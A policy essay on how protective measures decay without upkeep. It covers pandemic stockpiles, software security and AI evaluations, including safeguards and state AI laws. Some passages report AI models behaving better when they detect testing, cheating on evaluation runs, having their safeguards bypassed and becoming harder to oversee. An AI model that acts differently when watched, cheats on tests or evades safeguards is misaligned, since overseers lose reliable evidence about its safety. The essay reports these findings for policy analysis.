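If 50 million workers each use one disposable mask a day, covering a 90-day wait for new masks requires a stockpile of 4.5 billion, which costs $900 million a year to replace. Each month taken off the wait saves $300 million a year, so a government could reasonably pay mask makers up to that much a year to be able to respond a month sooner. Stocking reusable respirators for most workers costs only $150 million to $250 million a year in total, so shortening the wait would then save little. Standby production makes sense mainly for vaccines and other products that nobody can make until they know the pathogen.

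Standby factories also face problems in a severe pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites a federal plan that expects up to 40% of workers to be absent, so mask makers would need respirators for their own staff before they could make any for others. The memo proposes letting employers buy options on future production instead of stockpiling respirators, but it acknowledges that workers could be exposed before deliveries arrived.

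Without a steady buyer, extra capacity disappears soon after each emergency. According to Watney, the American mask maker Prestige Ameritech spent over $1 million on equipment and hired 150 people during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. By the time it was ready, demand had fallen, and the company nearly went bankrupt. Congress has since rescinded payments that were meant to keep American mask production ready after Covid-19.

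Europe's payments may not last either. The EU set aside only €5.4 million for health crisis preparedness between 2014 and 2020. The far larger health programme that followed Covid-19 ends in 2027, and the deepest of its later cuts is due that year. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, reports that research funding for medical countermeasures already fell between 2024 and 2025. If the EU stopped paying, the reserved plants could switch to other products and reassign their trained staff within months. By contrast, a reusable respirator bought in 2026 would probably still protect its wearer in 2032 without any further spending.

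## Software defences against AI-assisted attacks

Software that nobody changes loses protective value through obsolescence, whereas a respirator physically decays even in its box. A program stored in 2026 will be identical in 2032, but it will probably be less safe to use because attackers will know more about its flaws and have better tools for exploiting them.

Most software does change, though, as developers add features, and new code brings new flaws. Programs also rely on free components whose volunteer maintainers get tired or leave. In 2024 an engineer discovered a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone had spent about two years helping its overstretched maintainer, gained permission to publish new versions, and then added the back door to one.

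A patch (a correction to existing software) fixes a flaw permanently, but only on computers whose owners install it. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to disrupt English hospitals that had not installed the patch. A patch can also increase the danger to people who don't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

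### How long flaws survive

Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated how long security flaws in large open-source projects last before someone fixes them. The average was about four years, ranging from about two in the Chromium browser to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, so if λ is the average lifetime, the share of flaws left after t years is

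share left = e^(−t/λ)

Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) uses this curve to argue that code gets safer as it ages. It calculates that five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code if flaws last as long on average as they did in the study, and 7.4 times fewer if they last as long as Google observed in Android and Chromium. Those ratios imply average lifetimes of about 4.1 and 2.5 years.

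| Average lifetime of a flaw | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (Android and Chromium) | 14% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 4.1 years (average in the 2022 study) | 29% | 9% | 1% |
| 7 years (OpenSSL) | 49% | 24% | 6% |

The number of flaws in old code falls only because people find and fix them, so a program without maintainers keeps every flaw it has. The measured lifetimes cover only flaws that somebody eventually found. If everyone stopped examining a program after five years, the data would show few old flaws, however many remained.

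Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, according to the AI company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The two versions came out about two months apart, so few of the extra flaws can have been new. Most had probably survived earlier searches, which suggests that old code contains more flaws than the curve implies.

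### Android's move to safer languages

Many of the worst flaws are mistakes in how a program handles memory. For example, a program might write past the end of the space it reserved for a photo, which can let an attacker run their own code. Programmers have to avoid such mistakes themselves in C and C++, while Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them automatically.

Google's Android team began moving new work to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Their number also fell, to a projected 36 in 2024, so the drop in share was not just the result of other flaws increasing. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

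Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. The improvement came because developers were adding far fewer new flaws while continuing to fix old ones. Google concludes that rewriting old code is usually not worth the effort. By its figures, rewriting five-year-old code removes only 14% to 29% as many flaws as writing the same amount of new code in a safe language would prevent. Mozilla's experience weakens this argument a little, because rewriting removes more flaws if old code contains more of them than anyone thought.

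Google has found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. One flaw is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval is only about 1.1 per million lines. A bigger problem with the comparison is that researchers have had many more years to search the older code, so the true gap is probably smaller.

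Safer programming languages can also reduce upkeep. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that the team reverses medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Each time a programmer changes the code, the compiler (the program that turns code into a working application) repeats most of the safety checks at almost no cost. But about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", which the compiler can't fully check. Rust also doesn't prevent mistakes such as forgetting to require a password.

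### Keeping a proof up to date

Formal verification gives a much stronger guarantee, a computer-checked mathematical proof that code does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs on a computer can do. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported that proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took about 11 person-years, plus nine more on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. At the same rate, a proof for Android's Rust code would take more than 6,000 person-years.

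The proof applies to one version of the code, so developers who change the kernel also have to repair the proof. A new command that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to re-verify. A change to how programs reply to each other's messages altered less than 5% of the code but required about a person-year of proof work, because it affected many other parts of the kernel. A team that made one such change every year would need a full-time specialist to keep the proof of a very small program current.

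AI should greatly reduce this cost, because models can now write long proofs and a computer rejects any that are wrong. People would still have to check that the specification correctly describes what the software should do.

A proof can also become less useful while remaining correct. In 2018 researchers showed that common processors leak secrets through small differences in timing. The seL4 proofs did not cover timing, so they guaranteed less than some users may have assumed.

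### Encryption that gets cheaper to break

Encryption can become obsolete even if its code is flawless, because it relies on some calculation requiring more computing power than attackers have. RSA, a common method for encrypting messages and signing software, uses a large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who works out the primes can break the key. Keys of 1,024 bits, about 309 digits long, were once standard.

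In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two results that AI agents working with cryptographers had obtained on these keys (described in Antipov 2026, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*). Another group had forged a 1024-bit signature in September, using as much computing as one processor core does in 1,380 years. The agents repeated the calculation with 391 core-years, mostly because they wrote better code. At an assumed 3 cents per core-hour, the price of a forgery fell from about $360,000 to about $100,000 in about two months.

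The forgery attack is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker must get the signing system to answer about four billion requests. A retired key that no longer signs anything is therefore safe from new attempts. DeepMind tested the attack on a software imitation of a signing system.

DeepMind's other result is a method for factoring keys in bulk, which needs no access to a signing system. After preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, each further key would take about a thirtieth of the usual amount. Breaking 100 keys would then take as much computation as breaking 4.3 separately. These savings are only calculated, because nobody has implemented the method. Factoring a single 1024-bit key would still take 500,000 to a million core-years.

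Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. But the safety margin of older, shorter keys is shrinking. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips in September to factor an 896-bit number, the second factoring record in 16 days.

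Old keys stay in use partly because people need to verify signatures on contracts and software from years ago. The US standards agency NIST therefore still lets organisations check signatures made with 1024-bit keys, though it has long barred them from making new ones. Unless a trusted timestamp shows when someone signed a document, a new forgery could pass for an old signature. Old keys are also hard to replace because some devices have their encryption built into chips, and because two systems that communicate have to change together.

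### Replacing encryption before it fails

On 2 December 2026 US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which should resist the quantum computers that could one day break RSA. A presidential order from June already requires agencies to move their most important systems by 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures, and all other systems by 2035.

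In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch to newer encryption quickly. This is good advice because encryption can fail retroactively. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Upgrading in 2035 won't protect a message copied in 2026. If a hospital uses old encryption in 2034 to send a medical record that must stay private for 20 years, that encryption has to last until 2054.

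The replacements also decay. Days before the government's warning, Anthropic published theoretical results that it said lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic also says that one of its researchers had earlier worked with Mythos Preview on an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a newer signature scheme still under review. Each bit of effective key size doubles the attacker's work, so halving the key size cuts that work by far more than half. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards but wants cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

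*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that past projections of how long encryption will stay secure may be too optimistic. It estimates that a long-shot idea for factoring large numbers might cost a million dollars to develop with human experts, whereas AI can generate and test a thousand such ideas for a few hundred dollars. Most will be useless, but decades without a successful attack are weaker evidence of safety if people could afford to try only a few ideas a year. Organisations should therefore buy systems that let them change the encryption method without replacing the hardware.

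### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let owners of important software search for flaws before attackers had equally capable AI. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. By July the project had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

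Outsiders can't tell how many of these the partners have fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without announcing it. Open-source software is easier to track. Anthropic scans it separately and publishes counts, though the counts don't all measure the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Flaws | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Reported to 281 open-source projects | 1,596 | 97 (6%) |
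| 2 November | All findings, most of them not yet public | 37,966 | 217 (0.6%) |
| 30 November | Identified in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |

The May figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance. The early November figures come from Anthropic's public ledger, as quoted in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the most recent count.

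VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls the 217 repairs a staggering failure, but that number is almost certainly too low. Two months earlier, Anthropic's dashboard already showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Comparing repairs with all 37,966 findings is also unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) similarly concludes that the criticism is partly right and partly misreads the figures.

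Repair is slow even by the best count. If the counts from late May and late November are comparable, maintainers patched about 2.8 flaws a day. At that rate, the 4,458 still unpatched would take more than four years to fix, about as long as an average flaw survived before AI was used to find them. These counts treat a flaw as patched once the project's own code is changed, and it is unknown how many users have installed the patches.

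People cause most of the delay. Serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Many reports also matter less than the AI suggested. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In October, Anthropic began sending reports without human review to projects that opted in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Of 34 published reports on curl, a data transfer tool, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated six as low severity.

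Companies that fix their own code move much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to cut the time before it publishes serious flaws to 30 days, whereas the industry usually allows 90. Thirty days is enough to deal with one report, but probably too short for a volunteer maintainer who has fifty.

The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches strange and objected to Anthropic withholding details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic can reasonably withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it has no good reason to publish totals that don't match.

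### The attacks of 2026

Criminals also use AI. In May, Google reported the first hacking group it had seen using an AI-generated exploit for a previously unknown flaw, to bypass multi-factor login (Curry, 2026, *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*). Such cases still seem unusual. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic had helped to discover. This is weak evidence of how dangerous the flaws were, because the project aimed to get them repaired before criminals could use them.

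Anthropic gives defenders mostly familiar advice. It recommends installing patches faster and following the basic controls from bodies such as NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, including secure default settings, multi-factor login and thorough logs. These controls help even when a patch arrives late, and if an attacker gets past one, another may still work.

These defences need regular upkeep. Staff have to install each patch, remove the accounts of people who have left, check that nobody has loosened the security settings and read the logs. If an organisation neglects these tasks, even for a week, persistent attackers will probably find the resulting weakness.

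### What lasts if nobody looks after it

Software defences vary widely in how long they work without maintenance. The periods below are rough judgements for an organisation that sets up a defence and then neglects it.

| Defence | Lasts unattended for | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Decades, if the code and hardware stay the same | A false assumption, or a change without a new proof |
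| Rewriting in a safer language | Many years | Flaws of other kinds |
| Offline backups | Years for old records, days for current ones | New data, or a disk that fails unnoticed |
| One-off repair | Months to a few years | Attackers finding a different flaw |
| Staffed monitoring | Hours or days | Nobody responding to an alarm |

Verification ranks highest only for software that doesn't change, such as the controller in a pump. For a browser that changes every month, a safer language is probably a longer-lasting defence, because the compiler checks each change, while a proof needs a specialist to update it. One-off repairs rank low, even though each one is permanent, because fixing one vulnerability does little about the next.

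Offline backups are unusual among defences because they stay almost as useful when attackers improve. An AI agent that takes over a company's whole network still can't erase a disk in a locked cupboard. But the backups go out of date, and a company that has never practised restoring them may discover during an attack that it doesn't know how or that they don't work.

Monitoring decays fastest, as it did with the Canadian stockpile's freezers, where the drugs were safe only if somebody responded in time. It is still worth paying for because it can detect attacks that use unknown flaws. AI can monitor the logs all night, but staff who rely on it may lose the skill to investigate without it.

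### Will AI make defence cheaper faster than attack?

Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage eventually. Developers can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, while attackers have to wait until it is released. Several Glasswing partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times faster than before. A program contains a finite number of flaws, so if developers add new ones more slowly than they remove old ones, attackers will have fewer and fewer to find. AI can also help with work that was once too expensive, such as rewriting old components and repairing proofs after the code changes.

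Those who think AI favours attackers argue that flaws are harder to fix than to find. An attacker can easily test whether an exploit works, and needs only one that does. A patch has to fix the flaw without breaking anything else, and then millions of people have to install it. AI-written patches can also introduce new flaws, according to The Hacker News, which cites work by the security firms 1Password and Veracode. Developers also use AI to write far more new code, which needs defending too.

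Equal gains in speed can therefore favour attackers. Suppose that attackers discover a particular flaw at a rate of 10% a year, and that defenders, once they find it, take six months to repair it and install the patch everywhere. The chance that attackers discover the flaw in those six months is about 5%. If AI makes attackers ten times faster, the chance rises to 39%. To bring it back to 5%, defenders would have to repair the flaw and install the patch everywhere in 18 days, and finding flaws sooner would not make that work any faster.

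How much AI helps defenders depends on who controls the software. A company that writes a browser or runs a cloud service can find a flaw, fix it and update every copy within days, and AI is probably already making upkeep cheaper for them. Open-source volunteers are worse off until someone pays for more maintainers or AI patches become reliable enough to need little review. Owners of old hospital scanners and factory controllers may not benefit at all. If the manufacturer no longer issues patches, these owners can only disconnect the machine or buy a new one.

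## Tests, safeguards and watchdogs for AI models

Developers test AI models to judge whether they are safe to release, and add safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. Both become less effective over time. The test questions stay fixed while the models get better, much as an old factory controller's software stays the same while attackers improve. The safeguards protect less once other companies' models can do the same things.

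### An exam that models were supposed to fail

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. It is saturated when the strongest models all score near the maximum, so researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular benchmark of academic knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offered a much harder replacement, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects.

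Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the exam. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected it if the models got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and reviewers with graduate degrees cut these down to 2,500. The prize fund of $500,000 comes to $200 for each question in the final set, but most of the work was unpaid. If each of the 13,000 questions took three hours to write and one to review, the exam took about 52,000 hours, or 30 years of one person's work.

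The scores rose quickly. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper about a different reasoning test, gives the top score on the public leaderboard early that year. The April figures, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, come from hugobowne's notes, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date | Best reported score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8% | No tools |
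| Early 2026 | About 38% | Public leaderboard |
| April 2026 | 56.8% | No tools |
| April 2026 | 64.7% | With web search and other tools |
| November 2026 | 74.2% | With tools |

The rise from 8% to 74.2% somewhat exaggerates the improvement. The first models had no web search, and the organisers had removed the questions that models of the time could answer, which lowered the early scores by design. The scores without tools are a fairer comparison. On those, the share of questions that the best model got wrong fell from 92% to 43% in about 15 months, a loss of roughly 45% a year, compared with 20% a year for a mask with a five-year shelf life.

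The exam isn't saturated yet. Because it has 2,500 questions, a score of 74% has a margin of error of less than two percentage points. Anthropic lists its own Opus 5.5 at 67.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. But experts dispute some of the official answers, so the practical maximum is below 100%.

A model with web access may also find the answers to published questions, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for signs of copying. Phan and colleagues kept some questions private for the same reason. Private questions stay useful for longer, but outsiders can't check them.

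### Losing the reassurance of a low score

Saturation matters most for safety when a developer wants to show what its model can't do. A model that fails an easier version of a dangerous task probably can't do the real one, but the developer learns much less from a pass, because many harmless models might pass too.

Anthropic's tests had ruled out the abilities that would trigger its next level of precautions in earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests in early 2026. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders have good reason to want more than the opinions of a company's own employees. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,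 describes the case and predicts that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the best models.

Other testing methods also become less reliable over time. METR ran randomised trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR considered this method unreliable by February 2026 because some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. As a tool becomes indispensable, fewer people are willing to work without it. According to the same report, AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and behave better as a result, so a test of behaviour can lose value even if its questions stay hard.

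### Tasks that keep getting longer

METR's best-known measure avoids a fixed maximum score by expressing ability as a length of time. Skilled people first do each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. A curve relates its chance of success to the time a person needs:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

T is the time the task takes a person, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than ordinary work.

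Each set of tasks can measure AI capabilities only up to a limit, although the measure itself has no maximum. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but in its next progress report it already described the larger set as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

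METR then built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time had been a little over six months.

Doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year. If a set of tasks gives reliable results up to a length L, and the best model is now at H, then

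months until the set is too easy = 3.6 × log₂(L/H)

With the best model able to handle 27-hour tasks, a set of test tasks that can measure models up to 108 hours would stay useful for about seven months. Doubling the length of every task would add only 3.6 months.

Timing people on tasks costs more as the tasks get longer. The METR staff member's essay estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost $1 million. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, shocked many academics in 2024 by costing around $100,000. At the same hourly cost, having two people each complete 50 tasks of 320 hours would take 32,000 hours and cost $10 million. One person would need eight weeks to finish a single task, during which the best model's horizon would grow by about 40%. At some point evaluators will have to rely on estimated times or stop comparing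 AI with people in this way.

### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. A model's horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

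Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is far messier. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's measure give horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data show at an 80% success rate, and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to treat 27 hours as the length of job an AI can take over from an employee. It matters less for maintaining tests, which depends on how fast models outgrow the tasks that evaluators can build and score.

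Tests of judgment may last longer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tests need people to mark every answer, which shifts some of the cost from building new tasks to running each test. The first result also suggests that evaluators can't yet leave test design to AI.

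### Safeguards protect only the model they are on

Claude Fable 5.2 has advanced abilities in biology and cybersecurity, so Anthropic screens questions on both subjects. In most applications, a flagged cybersecurity question goes to the older Opus 4.8 and a flagged biology question goes to Opus 5. Researchers with legitimate needs can apply for fuller access.

The safeguards on every system that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested by December 2025 could still be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its experts needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a fortyfold increase. That would deter a casual user, but probably not a skilled, determined group.

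Even a perfect safeguard would be useful for only a limited time, because it prevents misuse of only one company's model. A rival model with the same abilities may have no safeguards or, as Bernardi and colleagues warned, may lose them once its weights are public. The safeguard on Fable 5.2 may work as well in 2028 as it does now, but by then attackers will probably be able to use another model instead.

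Safeguards can also get in the way of testing. Anthropic keeps users' questions to its Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of Claude Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. The foundation's caution is understandable, since a private test is very hard to replace once it leaks.

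### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments use the time a safeguard lasts to prepare. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards.

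Her argument depends on the difference between training the best model, which keeps getting more expensive, and reaching any fixed level of ability, which quickly gets cheaper after somebody first does it. Governments can therefore realistically watch the few companies at the frontier. But helping a novice attack a power grid requires a fixed level of ability, so a ban would have to cover more and more people with ever cheaper equipment, becoming more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear controls have been costly too, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention points out that they could at least rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

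Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train the operators of power and water systems, build new abilities into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stock protective equipment. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying open releases for a limited time and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

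She acknowledges that the idea has limits. If AI advances fast enough to create several new threats at once, she doubts society would cope. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people already have much more dangerous, which would leave no buffer. The argument covers misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

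### How long is the buffer?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Restricted access to this class of model therefore lasted about two months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that models with openly released weights trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The best open models are still some months behind.

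Three months is probably too short an estimate for dangerous abilities. Developers of open models have an incentive to do well on popular benchmarks, and a high score doesn't guarantee equal skill at a long and difficult attack. The largest open models also need expensive hardware. Toner thought an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster could often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. But the theft of a model's weights could end the buffer in a day. A reasonable planning range is three to twelve months before a capable group can use an unguarded model, and perhaps another year before almost anyone can.

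Few of the defences in earlier sections can be ready in that time. A company can patch its own software within weeks, and mask makers need about three months to raise production. The Public Health Agency of Canada took nine months just to write an action plan after its freezer failure, and the agreement to design higher levees east of New Orleans came nearly four years after the final plans. Adaptation buffers are therefore most useful for updating defences that already exist. Governments have to buy respirators and train emergency staff before they know which model will make these necessary.

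Buffers can also overlap. If developers reach a new dangerous ability every three months and each buffer lasts six months, defenders will be preparing for two abilities at any one time. Somebody has to do this work continuously for as long as AI keeps improving at this rate.

### Who does the testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2025 it advertised funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Two years at that rate would come to £4.4 million for each system, although much of the money pays for research on safeguards and other subjects. Congress allotted its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, about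 $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual funding.

Neither body publishes a staff turnover rate that could be compared with FEMA's, which lost 17% of its staff in 2025. Both compete for staff with AI companies, which can pay several times a government salary. The UK institute is so new that nobody has worked there for much longer than three years. If 20% of its staff leave each year and it replaces them at once, about half will eventually have at least three years' experience there. If 35% leave each year, only about 27% will. The American centre's first director left in February 2025, and a few months later the government renamed the centre and gave it a new mission.

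Testing is slow, even for bodies of this size. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon. Staff have to set up access, choose the tools that bring out the model's abilities, repair broken tasks and check by hand for runs in which the model cheated. METR has skipped some important models because it lacked capacity. The work is also getting harder. AISI had already raised the question in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and in December 2026 it reported that newer models are harder to oversee.

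### Access that depends on goodwill

Evaluators can't do much without access, and companies still mostly decide how much to give. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but kept the right to redact anything not public. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

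These were good terms for a voluntary arrangement, and readers learned more than they would have from a company's own report. But a company can offer worse terms next time, or refuse access. An evaluator that depends on goodwill also has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if it doesn't act on it. A legal right of access would last through changes of management, but three American state laws have so far taken only partial steps towards one.

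### Yearly duties in three states

California, New York and Illinois have each imposed continuing duties on large developers of frontier AI. New York's law covers those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

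| Law | In force | Main continuing duties | Annual independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and review it every year; publish a report with each new frontier model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use; report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
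| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Broadly similar to the other two | From 2028 |

How quickly a duty becomes outdated depends on what triggers it. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about six months, so an annual audit that examined only the current model would miss most of the models the public had used. California avoids this problem by requiring a report on each new model. An annual audit is better suited to things that change slowly, such as whether a company follows its own framework, who can delay a release and whether staff can report problems safely.

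Illinois's audit requirement is probably the most valuable of these duties, because the company no longer assesses itself. Its value will depend on the auditors' competence and independence. Few people can judge the safety work of a frontier developer, and many of them have worked for one. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will also have a reason to be lenient, because they will want to be hired again.

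### What survives a new model

A test score starts to go out of date when the next model appears, and a filter tuned to one model may need retraining for its successor. METR's larger set of tasks was nearly saturated within months. METR has replaced or extended its tasks twice, but it still uses the time-horizon method it introduced in March 2025.

Software for running tests also lasts fairly well. METR built its own system, Vivaria, in 2023 and switched in 2026 to Inspect, a free system from the UK's AISI. Sharing tools spreads the cost of maintaining them, and other evaluators are affected less if one body loses its funding. AISI released more of its research software in June 2026 and has agreements to work with Germany and Australia.

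Experienced evaluators can apply what they learn from one model to the next, such as how to spot a model that is cheating. Like emergency staff, they need regular work to keep these skills. They are unusual because the rapid release of new models, which ruins their tests, also keeps them in practice. Resignations are a greater danger to these skills than lack of practice.

Legal duties last longest because a legislature has to act to remove them, though a federal law could override all three state laws at once.

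### Duties that outlive their purpose

Critics of such laws can object to this durability. A rule written for the models of 2025 may still require the same tests in 2035, when every model passes them. Companies would then spend scarce expert time on paperwork, and the public might mistake a pass for proof of safety. Britain's experience supports the worry, since its pandemic strategy was badly flawed despite a legal duty to keep emergency plans.

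The definitions in these laws can become obsolete too. California's law defines a frontier model partly by the computing used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Toner's point about falling costs implies that developers will reach today's dangerous abilities with less and less computing, so models that the law should cover could fall below the threshold. The law requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

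Legislators would do better to make permanent the duties to report incidents, publish a framework and admit auditors, and to put specific tests and computing thresholds in regulations that lapse after two years unless an official renews them. A company could then stop running a test that was no longer useful, while the auditor kept the right to ask what had replaced it. An expiry date for the whole law would also remove useless duties, but it would create a worse problem because useful duties could lapse too. American shelter supplies lapsed because they needed new money from Congress, while Finland and Switzerland kept building because their duties continued by default.

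## What upkeep costs if AI risk lasts ten years, fifty years or indefinitely

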